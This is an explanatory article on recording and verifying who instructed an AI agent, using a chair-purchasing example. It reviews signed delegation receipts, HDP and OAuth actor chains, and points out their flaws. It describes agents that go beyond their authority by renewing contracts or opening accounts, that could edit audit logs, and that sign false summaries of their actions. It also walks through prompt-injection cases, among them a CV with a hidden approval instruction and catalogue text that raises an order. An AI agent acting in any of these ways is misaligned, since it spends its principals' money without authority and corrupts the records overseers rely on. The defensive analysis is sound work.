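# Provenance and audit of the instructions given to AI systems

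## What has to be proved about an AI system's instructions

The provenance and audit of instructions is the practice of recording what people told an AI system to do, who told it, and what the system then did, in a form that an outsider can check. It borrows from police handling of evidence, the audit trails that banks and hospitals keep, and cryptography. Interest in it has grown with agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools as well as producing text. When an agent misreads a request or follows one from the wrong person, the result can be a payment or a signed contract rather than just a bad answer, and somebody will later want to know on whose authority the agent acted.

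Suppose an office manager types an order telling an AI purchasing agent to buy up to 10 office chairs from approved suppliers by Friday, at no more than $200 each. She and her company are the agent's principals, meaning the people or organisations whose authority it acts under. The company rents the agent from a procurement service, the operator, which deploys the system and configures it for users. The developer is the laboratory that trained the underlying language model. Forty chairs then arrive at $290 each. The manager denies having ordered them, and the procurement service produces a log with her name on the order. The log's credibility depends on several separate facts, and proof of one is easily mistaken for proof of the rest.

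### Where an agent's instructions come from

The manager's sentence is only part of what steers the purchase. An agent's intent set is all the objectives, instructions and limits in force for it at a given moment, and these come from at least six places:

- Training, through which the developer gives the model its general objectives and prohibitions.
- The system prompt, the standing text that an operator or developer places before every conversation. Here it might contain the list of approved suppliers.
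- The user's request.
- Messages from other agents, such as a budgeting agent that reports how much the furniture account still holds.
- Memory, the notes that the system saved in earlier sessions ("this office prefers mesh backs").
- Documents and tool results: catalogue pages, e-mails, database records, the output of a price search.

Developers try to rank these sources. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, puts "root" rules at the top. These come only from the document itself, and nobody can override them. The lower levels are, in order, system-level rules that only OpenAI can issue, instructions from developers, instructions from users, and guidelines that context alone can override. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some. OpenAI uses "developer" to mean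 a customer who builds on its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls such a customer an operator, and counts itself, operators and end users as Claude's principals. "Operator" is the clearer word, because "developer" can then refer to the company that trained the model.

The ranking assumes that somebody knows what the intent set contains, but often no single party does. OpenAI may insert system messages that its customers don't know about, and users may not see the customers' messages. Customers may submit "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software drops part of it, and the user may not know which part. The user, the operator and the developer could each keep an honest record of the same conversation, and the three records could disagree.

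Unlike other sources of instructions, training leaves no text in the conversation that anyone could sign or log. A published specification is good evidence of what the developer wanted but weaker evidence of what the model learned. OpenAI, for example, concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" its specification.

### One stream of text

Everything else on the list reaches the model in the same way. In OpenAI's *harmony response format*, for example, the published input format for its open-weight gpt-oss models, software joins all the messages into a single string. A marker opens each message, a short header gives its role (system, developer, user, assistant or the name of a tool), a second marker introduces the content, and a third ends the message. The software then turns the string into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model works on, and the markers become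 numbers in the same sequence. The supplier list, the manager's order and a supplier's catalogue page would follow one another in that sequence.

The role in the header is only the application's statement of where a message came from. According to OpenAI, the application, never the model, sets the role. In the same document, the user role covers what end users type and is also a "catch-all" for any other data given to the model. If the procurement service's software files a supplier's e-mail under "user", the model has no independent way to find out where it came from.

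Inside the model the distinction gets weaker still. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the model's first step, which replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) from one shared table. The token for "chair" gets the same vector whether the manager typed it or a supplier did, and no tag travels with it. The model also receives information about position, which tells it where a token stands in the sequence and nothing about who wrote it. Suppose an ideal observer looks at one such representation and must guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each being equally likely. The lowest error rate it can reach is

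P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources' representations lie: 0 if they are distributed identically, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the best possible guesser is still wrong 5% of the time.

This preprint proves less than its title may suggest. For single tokens the result is close to trivial, since orders and catalogues use the same words. For the model's later internal states, which already mix in the surrounding context and the role markers, Pant and colleagues assume rather than prove that trusted and untrusted text overlap. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) give some evidence for this assumption in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. The models they examined identified the speaker from how the text sounded, even when the role label indicated a different speaker. The theorem also does not cover designs that enforce separation,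 such as those in which a program outside the model decides whether a purchase may go ahead.

The practical consequence is prompt injection, in which material an AI system reads contains text that the system treats as an instruction or that steers its decision. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve him for interview. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which programmers fixed with parameterised queries. These pass the user's input separately so that the database can never run it as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever have a complete fix, because internally "there is only ever 'next token'". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large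 Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. Mostafavi (2026) observes in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that agents widen the problem because they use natural language as input data, as control logic and as the protocol between components, all at the same time.

While the software assembles the string, it can record which piece came from the manager and which from the catalogue. If it does not, nobody can count on recovering that information from the model later.

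### Provenance, custody and lineage

Courts have dealt with a version of this problem for physical evidence. A police officer who finds a knife at a crime scene bags it, labels it and hands it to a laboratory technician, who tests it and passes it to an evidence clerk. Each of them records the date, the knife's condition and who received it next, and this record is called the chain of custody. If nobody can account for an interval, the defence can argue that somebody swapped or contaminated the knife and ask the court to exclude it. The record matters most for interchangeable items such as seized drugs, because one bag of white powder looks like another.

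Text is an extreme case of an interchangeable good because a copy is identical to the original and an edit leaves no physical mark. Many copies exist at once, so the record has to follow the particular copy the agent read.

*Provenance* is the record of where an instruction or output came from, for example that the $200 limit came from the office manager. *Custody* is the record of who held the instruction and could have changed it, from its source to its use. The limit passed through the manager's browser, the procurement service's server and a queue that the service's administrators can edit. *Lineage* is the record of which earlier instructions and data an output or command derives from. The final purchase command might derive from the manager's order, the supplier list, a catalogue page and a remembered preference for mesh backs. Archivists sometimes treat provenance and chain of custody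 as synonyms, but the distinction is useful for agents because an instruction can come from a good source and still pass through a place where a dozen people could rewrite it.

### Hashes, signatures, chains and timestamps

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. SHA-256, a common method, turns any input, from one word to a whole library, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing "10 chairs" to "11 chairs" gives a completely different one. Different inputs can share a hash because there are more possible inputs than hashes, but nobody knows a feasible way to find two that do. So anyone who recorded the hash of the manager's order on Monday can recompute it on Friday to see whether the text has changed. The check is unreliable if the hash is stored with the text, because whoever edits the text can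 replace the hash too.

A *digital signature* ties data to a key. The signer holds two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that she gives to everyone. Her software hashes the order and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the order, the signature and the public key can check that the private key was used to sign exactly that text. The check doesn't prove that the manager herself signed the order, because a thief with her laptop may also be able to produce a valid signature.

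A *hash chain* protects a sequence of records, such as a log. Each new hash covers the new record together with the hash before it:

hash(n) = H( hash(n−1) + record(n) )

Here H is the hash function and the plus sign means joining two pieces of data end to end. Altering record 3 changes hash 3 and every hash after it, so someone who kept a copy of the latest hash will notice. If nobody outside kept a copy, the log's owner can alter record 3, recalculate the later hashes and present a chain that looks intact. The owner can also cut records off the end, which leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. Transparency logs address both weaknesses by arranging hashes in a branching structure called a Merkle tree and by having outside parties, called witnesses, keep copies of the log's size and latest hash.

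To get a *trusted timestamp*, the manager's software sends the hash of her order to an independent timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the two together. The service never sees the order itself. Its signature shows that the text existed by that time, but not how much earlier she wrote it.

### Six separate claims

Someone who calls an instruction "verified" may mean any of six things.

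| Claim | What it asserts | One way it could fail in the chair order |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The text is unaltered | An administrator changes $200 to $290 in the queue before the agent reads the order |
| Authenticity | A named party issued it | A supplier's salesman writes to the agent under the manager's name and raises the number to 40 |
| Authorisation | That party had the right to issue it | The manager did send the order, but she may spend only $1,000 without approval, and ten chairs at $200 cost $2,000 |
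| Completeness | Nothing is missing | An hour later the manager cut the number to six, and the log lacks that message |
| Execution | The system acted on it | The log contains the new order, but the agent worked from last year's, which it found in memory |
| Fidelity | It says what the person meant | The manager wanted adjustable desk chairs, and ten folding chairs at $30 satisfy every word she wrote |

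A valid signature supports integrity and, as long as nobody else can use the key, authenticity. It does little for the other four.

Proving that an instruction was authorised requires a second record, which states who may order what. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, describes an invoice-processing agent that finds a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be permissible, but renewal is outside the agent's task because it commits the company to a contract. Nobody authorised that commitment, even though every component of the system allowed the payment. The purchasing agent would also make an unauthorised commitment if it opened an annual account with a supplier to bring the price under $200. Signed mandates are credentials that state what purchase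 a user has authorised an agent to make, and they are meant to let a shop or bank check that permission.

Authentication and authenticity are easy to confuse here. In OpenAI's guide, authentication establishes which agent is executing, while authenticity in the table concerns who issued the instruction. A company can know exactly which agent placed the order without knowing who told it to.

Completeness is hard to prove because an omission may leave no trace. If an outsider holds a later hash, a hash chain reveals that someone removed a record from the middle, but it cannot reveal a message that nobody logged. An operator that stores everything it sent to the model may still lack the system messages that the model's developer added.

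Proving execution requires showing both that the model received this text and that this text, rather than something else in the stream, led to the purchase. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software is running, helps prove the first. The second is harder to prove and requires tracing the purchase's lineage. OpenAI asks companies to keep evidence that links the initiating principal to the agent, the task, the action and its effect, so that investigators can distinguish an attempt that a safeguard blocked from one that went through.

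Cryptography does not help establish fidelity. OpenAI's example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The chair order has several similar gaps. "By Friday" could refer to the purchase or the delivery, $200 may or may not include shipping, and a single chair satisfies "up to 10". The *Model Spec*'s remedy is for the assistant to ask a clarifying question when an action depends on what the user intended. If the agent restates the order in detail and the manager signs the restatement, the signature at least shows that she approved more exact wording, though she may not have read it.

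### Who might alter an instruction or its record

An outside attacker can often give an agent instructions without tampering with the log. He can write them into a page that the agent will read, or get them into the agent's memory, where, OpenAI warns, a harmful influence can persist across tasks and users. If he steals the manager's key, he can also sign his instructions, and even a log that works correctly will record them as the manager's.

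The operator, here the procurement service, is in a stronger position because it writes the system prompt, runs the servers and probably keeps the log. After an expensive mistake, it has a reason to alter the record. The manager may want to disown an order she regrets, and her signature on it protects the service against that. The model's developer can add system messages that neither the service nor the manager sees. It can also retrain the model, and the same signed order may then produce different behaviour even though every stored text is intact.

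An agent writes its own memory and often its own account of what it did. If the credentials it uses to file purchase orders also give it write access to the log's folder, it can change the log. This does not require bad intent; an agent told to free up disk space might delete old logs. OpenAI lists "control and audit tampering" among the failures that companies should test for, though it describes no case. In conventional audit practice, the process that writes the trail runs with higher privileges than the users it records, so they can neither stop the process nor edit the trail. Agents should be treated as such users, whatever other permissions they have.

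A safeguard can protect against some of these parties but not others. A hash chain on the procurement service's server will expose an intruder who edits one old entry without changing the later hashes. It offers very little protection against the service itself until the manager's company, or someone else with no stake in the service's reputation, holds a copy of the latest hash.

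## Signing an instruction before the system acts

If the office manager signs her order before the purchasing agent starts work, a later dispute can begin from a text she approved. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes that the user sign a delegation receipt, a file that states what the agent may do, for how long, and under which operator instructions. Nelson objects that current practice, which relies on a chat message or a ticked consent box, leaves only the operator's account of what the user authorised. A regulator investigating the operator then has to rely on the operator's own logs.

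The protocol is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that Ryan Nelson submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It has not been adopted as a standard. The first version is dated 26 April 2026, and ten more followed within seven weeks. The version of 22 May has fourteen checks and an expiry date of 22 November 2026. Its June successor, *Agent Delegation Receipts* (2026), adds a fifteenth check and expires on 15 December. Nelson requests "informational" status, so the protocol would not become a standard even if the IETF published it. In *Individual Submission* (2026), a message to an IETF mailing list in May, he invites feedback. He has a commercial interest, since the May version directs readers to a hosted service from his company, Authproof. He describes his implementation as an alpha prototype.

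### From the operator's instructions to the first action

The procurement service first shows the manager the instructions it intends to give the agent, along with proposed permissions, prohibitions and dates. She reviews them and signs with her private key. The signed receipt then goes to an append-only log, preferably one that no single party controls. The log adds a trusted timestamp and returns an inclusion proof, which shows that the receipt is in the log. The agent may act only after the software has confirmed that proof.

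Because the log supplies the time, the service cannot invent a receipt after the chairs arrive and backdate it to Monday. Each log entry needs to hold only the receipt's hash, the timestamp, a sequence number, a hash of the submitter's public key and the hash of the previous entry. Someone reading the log cannot see what the manager ordered. The manager cannot recover a lost receipt from it either, so she should keep her own copy.

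Nelson requires the log to confirm the entry before the agent starts, but none of his numbered checks tests the inclusion proof. A developer who implemented only those checks would accept a receipt that never reached the log.

### What the manager signs

A shortened receipt for the chairs might look like this. The hashes are invented and cut short.

```
{
  "scope": {
    "allowedActions": [
      {"operation": "read",  "resource": "supplier-catalogue"},
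      {"operation": "write", "resource": "purchase-orders"}
    ],
    "deniedActions": [
      {"operation": "write", "resource": "supplier-accounts"}
    ]
  },
  "boundaries": ["deny:delete:*", "deny:write:supplier-accounts"],
  "timeWindow": {
    "notBefore": "2026-10-05T09:00:00Z",
    "notAfter":  "2026-10-09T17:00:00Z"
  },
  "operatorInstructions": "Buy up to 10 office chairs from approved
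      suppliers by Friday, at no more than $200 each.",
  "operatorInstructionsHash": "sha256:4f1c...",
  "toolSchemaHash": "sha256:a27e...",
  "trustedSources": ["user", "system_prompt"],
  "publicKey": "(the manager's public key)",
  "signature": "(made with her private key)"
}
```

The scope is the machine-readable list of what the agent may and may not do. Each entry pairs an operation with a resource. Any action not listed as allowed is forbidden, and a denial overrides a permission. Nelson bans ordinary language from these entries because a program cannot reliably decide what a phrase like "manage email" permits.

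Boundaries are prohibitions that the operator cannot waive later, and every receipt must have at least one. Nelson's recommended default contains a mistake. He intends it to forbid writing, deleting and running programs except where the allowed list permits them, but he expresses the first part as "deny:write:*", which he defines in the June version as a ban on all writing. The boundary check refuses any action that matches it, so an agent whose receipt has the default boundaries could never place the chair order. His sample receipt has the same conflict, since it lets an agent write to a calendar while its boundaries deny every write.

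The time window turns "by Friday" into an exact hour. The instruction hash covers the text the service showed the manager, and the tool hash covers the descriptions the model is given of what each tool does and what information it needs. If the service later adds a tool for opening credit accounts, the tool hash changes and the agent has to stop. If a tool starts to behave differently but its description stays the same, the hash does not change and the agent would not stop.

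The trusted sources are those from which the agent may take instructions. Nelson calls the check for a trusted source the primary defence against prompt injection, but it applies only if the agent's software has labelled the action with its source, and an unlabelled action passes. The right label is also hard to determine. Suppose hidden text in a catalogue page causes the agent to order 40 chairs while carrying out the manager's request. The software might well label the order "user" because her request started the task, and the model has no reliable record of which text produced the number 40.

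### Two files with the same meaning

The following two files describe the same limits:

```
{"quantity": 10, "price": 200.0}
{"price":200,"quantity":10}
```

A program that reads the two versions will usually treat them as equivalent, but the differences in spacing, field order and the ".0" give them completely different hashes. If the manager's browser signed the first version and the verifier rebuilt the second, a genuine receipt would fail verification.

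Canonical serialisation avoids this by allowing only one way to write the same content. Under Nelson's rules, software sorts the field names but keeps lists in their original order, removes spaces outside quoted text, writes numbers in their shortest form and stores the result in UTF-8, a common text encoding. It also standardises characters such as "é", which a computer can store either as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The first file above then becomes identical to the second, so their hashes match.

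Small gaps in such rules can lead two carefully written programs to different results. An earlier version of the draft, also from May, covered only sorting, spaces and encoding, so it didn't specify whether to write 200 or 200.0. The version of 22 May fixes this but is ambiguous about which text to hash. In one passage Nelson leaves out the receipt's identifier, while in another he excludes only the signature and a stored copy of the signed text. Since the identifier is itself a hash of that text, the second reading would require the text to include its own hash. Developers will presumably choose the reading that works, but they may settle other details differently.

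These rules remove differences in notation and leave wording alone. "$200 each" and "$200 per chair" are still two texts with two hashes.

### When $200 becomes $2,000

Suppose the service edits its instructions on Tuesday so that the agent may pay up to $2,000 per chair. On Wednesday the agent asks to buy ten at $290. The verifier confirms that nobody has revoked the receipt, that the signature is valid, that the time window is open, that the scope permits purchase orders and that no boundary forbids them. All of this passes, because none of it concerns the price. Then the verifier hashes the current instructions:

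```
signed on Monday:   sha256:4f1c...
in use Wednesday:   sha256:d093...
result:             DENY, OPERATOR_INSTRUCTIONS_MISMATCH
```

The agent has to abandon the order, log the refusal and tell the manager. The hashes show only that the text changed, so somebody has to compare the two texts to find the extra zero. That is easy if the receipt includes the instructions in full, as this one does. Nelson also lets operators store them elsewhere and put only the hash in the receipt.

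A harmless edit also stops the agent until the manager signs again. This happens if the service corrects a typo, or if its software inserts the current date into the instructions each morning.

The service might instead alter the receipt. This should invalidate the signature, but Nelson's full algorithm has a flaw. A receipt carries its contents twice, once in readable fields and once in an encoded copy (omitted from the example above). The algorithm checks the signature against the encoded copy, then takes the permissions and the instruction hash from the readable fields without comparing the two. A dishonest service could therefore edit the fields without invalidating the signature. A shorter outline of the procedure in the same document would catch the edit, because it rebuilds the signed text from the receipt's body.

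A more basic problem is that if nobody changes anything and the agent pays $290, every check passes. The $200 limit exists only as words in the operator's instructions, and the verifier tests whether those words have changed, not whether the purchase obeys them. An appendix to the June version has an optional field for constraints such as amounts, but none of the fifteen checks evaluates it.

Nothing checks how many chairs the agent orders, either. A rule against reuse refuses a receipt presented twice in the same session, but the agent has to present its receipt before every action. Taken literally, the rule would let the agent search the catalogue and then stop it from buying, so it isn't a workable way to limit the agent to one order.

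### Who runs the checks

Nelson assigns the checks to the agent, which runs on the procurement service's servers, so the service could leave them out. It could also run them dishonestly, because the verifier receives the "current" instructions from the surrounding software. That software could send the $200 text to the verifier and the $2,000 text to the model, and the hashes would still match.

Nelson acknowledges part of this. He describes a compromised agent program that asks for permission, receives it and then ignores its limits. To address this, he adds two layers. Hardware would measure which verifier and model are running, and a component in the operating system's kernel would check a signed token whenever the agent opens a file, makes a network connection or starts a program. He considers every layer necessary. But in his prototype, software only imitates the hardware measurement,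 and the protocol's standard profile lets operators omit it. The kernel component could block a connection to an unapproved supplier, but it would probably not detect how many chairs the agent orders over a permitted connection.

A supplier or the company's finance system could run the checks before accepting an order. The service would then no longer decide whether an order passes, but the check on current instructions would still depend on what the service provided.

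Even if the service skips every check, the receipt is useful afterwards. If 40 chairs arrive at $290, the manager can produce a timestamped text that gives the figures as ten and $200, and the service has to explain the difference. Nelson also claims that the public log is enough to prove any departure from the signed instructions, without further trust in anyone. The log can show what the service promised to tell the agent, but proving a departure also requires evidence of what the service did tell it. In the first version's abstract, Nelson also wrote that the protocol "removes the operator as a trusted third party", but by 22 May he had softened this to "reduces reliance" on the operator.

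### The receipt against the six claims

The receipt gives good evidence of integrity, provided that the verifier reads the same text whose signature it tested.

Its evidence of authenticity is weaker than Nelson suggests. He argues that nobody without the private key can forge a signature, so a valid receipt in the log is "non-repudiable evidence" that the key's holder authorised its contents. But the verifier takes the public key from the receipt itself and doesn't check whose key it is. The procurement service could create a new pair of keys, sign an order for 40 chairs in the manager's name and log it before the purchase. Her company can defeat this by keeping its own register of employees' keys and rejecting receipts signed with any other key.

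Authorisation depends on facts outside the receipt. The manager's $1,000 spending limit still applies when her signature is valid. In the June version Nelson adds an optional hash of the signer's "authority state", so a verifier can detect a change after signing. If the company suspends the manager on Tuesday, the software can block the order or, under a milder setting, let it through with a request for fresh authorisation. Detecting the change does not establish that she had enough authority on Monday. Schrock's draft on authorisation receipts, also posted with the IETF, addresses this problem more directly. It requires someone other than the initiator to approve an action, and each approval works only once.

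The receipt does little to ensure completeness. If the manager tells the agent in a chat message to buy only six chairs, the signed order for ten stays valid until she revokes it. The correction counts only if she signs a replacement. Nelson requires the agent to log refusals as well as permitted actions, which would help an investigator notice repeated attempts to exceed the scope, but an agent that bypasses the verifier may log neither.

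For each action, the agent signs a log entry that records the receipt, the type of action, its destination and a hash of its contents. If the supplier kept the purchase order exactly as it arrived, an investigator could hash it and look for the same hash in the log. A match would connect the order to the receipt the agent cited, but would not show that the manager's instruction caused the order.

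Fidelity depends on how well the signed text matches what the manager wanted, and on how closely she read it.

### From a sentence to a list of permissions

The scope expresses the manager's request only as permission to write purchase orders. The quantity, price, kind of chair and supplier list appear only in the accompanying text, so the scope would also allow an order for a crate of staplers. Nelson gives a similar example, in which a user who allows an agent to write to a calendar may not intend it to delete every event.

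The protocol requires the manager to review all of this, but it cannot ensure that she understands it. The operator's instructions might run to several pages, and the permissions use names that a programmer chose. When she approves with a fingerprint, her device may show little more than the name of the website. If the agent needs to act outside the scope, it may ask her for a "micro-receipt" covering only that action. This rule is sensible for an unusual request, but after the tenth request in a morning, many people would probably approve without reading.

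Nelson addresses the problem with scope discovery. Before anyone signs, the agent attempts the task in a sandbox, a test environment where it cannot reach real resources. The software records everything the agent tries to use and drafts a scope from that list. The manager reads a plain-language summary and signs only what she approves. The receipt also records how many observations the software made, whether it ran out of time and which risks it flagged.

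This could produce a better list than guesswork. A manager may not know that buying chairs involves reading a tax table, but the trial run would show her. It could also show that the agent tries to open a supplier account, so she can refuse that permission in advance.

The trial shows what the agent tends to do, which is only indirect evidence of what the manager wants. If she skims the summary, the unwanted account becomes an approved action. A few simulated runs will also miss rare events. An agent that finds ten chairs in a test catalogue may look elsewhere when the real supplier has only four, and then need a permission that the trial did not reveal. The operator might also configure the agent to act more conservatively in the sandbox than in real use. Nelson defines no separate field for the summary, so the signature remains valid even if the summary leaves out a permission. He says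 that scope discovery narrows the gap between permission and intention but does not close it.

### Keeping, losing and revoking keys

This all assumes the manager controls her private key. She could use a physical security key or a passkey, which is a sign-in credential that she unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Nelson now recommends, but does not require, hardware custody, which keeps the private key in a protected part of the device. The earlier May version required users to sign through the web standard behind passkeys, but by 22 May Nelson had made this one option among others.

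According to a readme reproduced on Pkg Stats' *AuthProof SDK* page, his software also lets users manage their own keys or have a trusted custodian hold them. The second option is convenient, but whoever holds the manager's key can sign as her. If the procurement service held it, her signature would no longer protect her against the service.

Nelson advises users to replace keys at least every 90 days. After a theft, the victim must revoke every active receipt signed with the stolen key and record those revocations in the log before using a new key. But the verifier checks whether a particular receipt has been revoked, not whether its key was stolen. The thief could still sign a new receipt with the stolen key and include the matching public key, and the receipt would pass. The log's timestamp would stop him from dating it before the theft, which may help the manager in a later dispute. To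 block the purchase, her company would have to remove the stolen key from its own register and make the verifier check that register.

In the June version of the protocol, a user has to sign a revocation with the same key that signed the receipt, so a manager who loses the phone holding her key cannot revoke anything herself. The operator may do it for her, but the protocol was supposed to make her less dependent on the operator.

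A revocation can also take effect late. By default, a verifier may use a stored list of revocations that is up to an hour old, so a manager who revokes a receipt at 10:00 might still get chairs that the agent ordered at 10:40. If the verifier cannot confirm the receipt's status, it must refuse to act. Companies can partly automate revocation by having their sign-in system send a notice when an employee's session ends or her password changes. The notice revokes the linked receipt, but if it contains no receipt identifier, the software logs it and revokes nothing.

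## Passing authority from one agent to another

The procurement service may split the manager's order among several agents. For example, the purchasing agent might ask a search agent to find suitable chairs and an ordering agent to buy them. The ordering agent doesn't receive the manager's sentence, only a message from another program, such as "Order 10 task chairs, budget $2,000". It then sends the supplier a purchase order. If the manager has a signed receipt, it comes from the first step, when she gave the service her order.

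Information about whose authority the order rests on can get lost. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), existing access-control software reduces a chain of people and agents to one member, typically the latest caller. If the ordering agent also buys for the executive floor and may spend $10,000 there, the office manager's request could go through under that larger permission. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with less authority induces it to misuse its own.

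The request can also change as agents pass it on. Here, "up to 10" has become "10", and the limit of $200 per chair has become a limit on the total, so one chair could now cost $400 if the other nine were cheap enough. Dalugoda (2026), in *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)*, compares this drift to an intern who goes out for a coffee and comes back with a pound of beans. Every agent may have stayed within its authority. If so, no system refused anything, and there is no record of where the request changed.

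### A new token at each step

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program act for a person without knowing her password. The program presents a token, a credential it gets from an authorisation server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), also called RFC 8693, sets out how a program can trade one token for another. It has the IETF's consensus, unlike Nelson's draft and the other drafts discussed here.

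When the ordering agent takes over the purchase, the server can issue it a new token along these lines:

```
{
  "sub": "office-manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ordering-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" is the manager, whose authority is in use. The outer "act" is the ordering agent, which is now acting, and the inner "act" is the purchasing agent, which acted earlier. A service that receives this token must base its access decision on the manager and the ordering agent. The purchasing agent's entry is for information only.

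RFC 8693 doesn't require each agent to sign its own step, so anyone reading the chain has to trust the latest issuer to have preserved it. A server that left out the purchasing agent could still issue a valid token. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a proposed extension, addresses this weakness. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) also note that the standard has no common rules for preserving, disclosing and validating the chain over successive exchanges. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, they propose six profiles to supply these rules.

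A server can give the ordering agent a narrower token than the purchasing agent had, but Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that the exchange doesn't itself narrow the permission at each step. It also doesn't adjust the permission for what the agent has already done.

### The whole chain in one token

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) keeps the history in a single file that travels with the task. Its designer, Asiri Dalugoda, works for Helixar, an Auckland company that publishes software for the protocol. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, presents it as a complement to token exchange, which needs a reachable server at every step. A shortened HDP token for the chairs might contain:

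```
"principal": { "id": "office-manager" },
"scope": {
  "intent": "Buy up to 10 office chairs from approved
      suppliers by Friday, at no more than $200 each.",
  "max_hops": 3
},
"chain": [
  { "seq": 1, "agent_id": "purchasing-agent",
    "action_summary": "Find chairs, then have them ordered.",
    "parent_hop": 0, "hop_signature": "..." },
  { "seq": 2, "agent_id": "ordering-agent",
    "action_summary": "Order 10 task chairs, budget $2,000.",
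    "parent_hop": 1, "hop_signature": "..." }
]
```

The issuer, here the procurement service, first signs the manager's identity and request while the chain is still empty. This is the root signature. Each later step, or hop, then gets a signature that also covers everything before it:

hop signature(n) = Sign( root signature + signed hops 1 to n−1 + new hop n )

If someone edits hop 1, the signatures on hops 1 and 2 both fail. An auditor can check this offline with the issuer's public key. She can also compare the summaries with the manager's words and see that the limit per chair had disappeared by hop 2. According to Dalugoda, verifying a typical ten-hop chain takes under two milliseconds.

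### Who signs a hop, and what an agent could forge

The first public draft, Helixar's *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (2026), dates from March. Under its instructions, an agent signs with its own private key, but the signature is checked with the issuer's public key. Software that followed both instructions would reject every hop that an agent signed. Dalugoda's August version resolves this by having the issuer sign the root and every hop with a single key. The 6 October version keeps this arrangement. Signatures by individual agents are planned for a later version.

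A hop signature is therefore evidence that the issuer recorded a step, and weaker evidence of which agent took it. A dishonest ordering agent without the issuer's key can't rewrite the purchasing agent's hop. But it can report "Order 10 task chairs" while ordering 40, and the issuer may well sign that summary. If the issuer doesn't check which program is calling, the agent can also give another agent's name. As with a hash chain, it can remove the latest entries before passing the token on. In March, Helixar promised that verification would expose the removal of any hop, but both later versions treat a missing final hop as a separate problem. The agent could also hand the work to someone else without recording a hop.

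The procurement service can do far more because it holds the key. It could blame the ordering agent for something the purchasing agent did, or change the manager's request and re-sign the entire chain. If it had copied its key to every agent, each of them could do the same. The manager's own signature on her request, or a copy of the original token kept by her company, would expose the change. HDP permits a person to issue her own token but doesn't require it.

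The October draft has a partial remedy for false summaries. A component outside the agent's control, such as the gateway the agent uses to reach its tools, can record the hops. This doesn't protect the manager if the procurement service runs the gateway.

Dalugoda also changed the protocol's purpose in October. Earlier versions had agents verify the token before they acted. Now no service may use an HDP token to allow or refuse anything, and a missing or invalid token is only a finding for the auditor. He argues that a second check able to block actions would give attackers another way into the system. The change is sensible given how much the record depends on the issuer's honesty, but it means HDP would document an order for 40 chairs without stopping it.

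Haberkamp's *Intent Provenance Protocol (IPP)* (2026), also an individual draft, proposes a rival design in which a signed "Intent Token" accompanies every action. Helixar, describing an earlier version, objects that IPP agents must check a central list of revoked tokens before each action and that every token depends on a key belonging to the specification's author. IPP also requires a particular kind of decentralised identifier, while HDP accepts any label for the principal. Haberkamp's promotional site, khsovereign's *The Cryptographic Standard for AI Agent Accountability*, advertises proof "without a central server", which seems to conflict with Helixar's description. A central list lets a manager who changes her mind stop agents in the middle of a task, but agents can't safely act when the list is unreachable.

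### Prompts that carry their own limits

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, want software to check an agent's authority before each tool runs. Whenever an agent turns one instruction into another, it creates what they call an authenticated prompt:

P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

σ = Sign( H(text + id + parent + policy + metadata), agent's private key )

The text might be "Order 10 task chairs". The id identifies this prompt, the parent field identifies the prompt it came from, the policy lists what the agent may do, and σ is the signature. Each agent has its own key, and a registry links keys to agents, so the signature is better evidence of who wrote the prompt than an HDP hop signature. But the agent also signs the first prompt in the chain, so that signature shows what the agent recorded as the manager's request, not that she made it.

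Each prompt also carries the text, id and signature of its parent and of the root prompt, which is the manager's original request. A verifier can use the parent link to look back one step, and software can use the root link to compare the latest prompt with that request. The agent doesn't copy the prompts in between, so the lineage data don't grow as the chain lengthens.

A policy consists of allowed resources, denied resources and constraints such as a spending cap. When an agent derives a new prompt, the child's policy combines the parent's with those of the tool and the organisation:

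- allowed(child) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organisation)
- denied(child) = denied(parent) ∪ denied(tool) ∪ denied(organisation)
- constraints(child) = the strictest version of each constraint

The symbol ∩ means keeping only the items in all three lists, and ∪ means combining the lists. The calculation for the chair order might go as follows.

| | Manager's request | Ordering tool | Company | Ordering agent's policy |
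|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Supplier catalogue, purchase orders | Purchase orders, delivery dates | Supplier catalogue, purchase orders, delivery dates | Purchase orders |
| Denied | Supplier accounts | Past orders | Payroll | Supplier accounts, past orders, payroll |
| Quantity | 10 | 50 | No limit | 10 |
| Price per chair | $200 | No limit | $500 | $200 |
| Total without approval | $2,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

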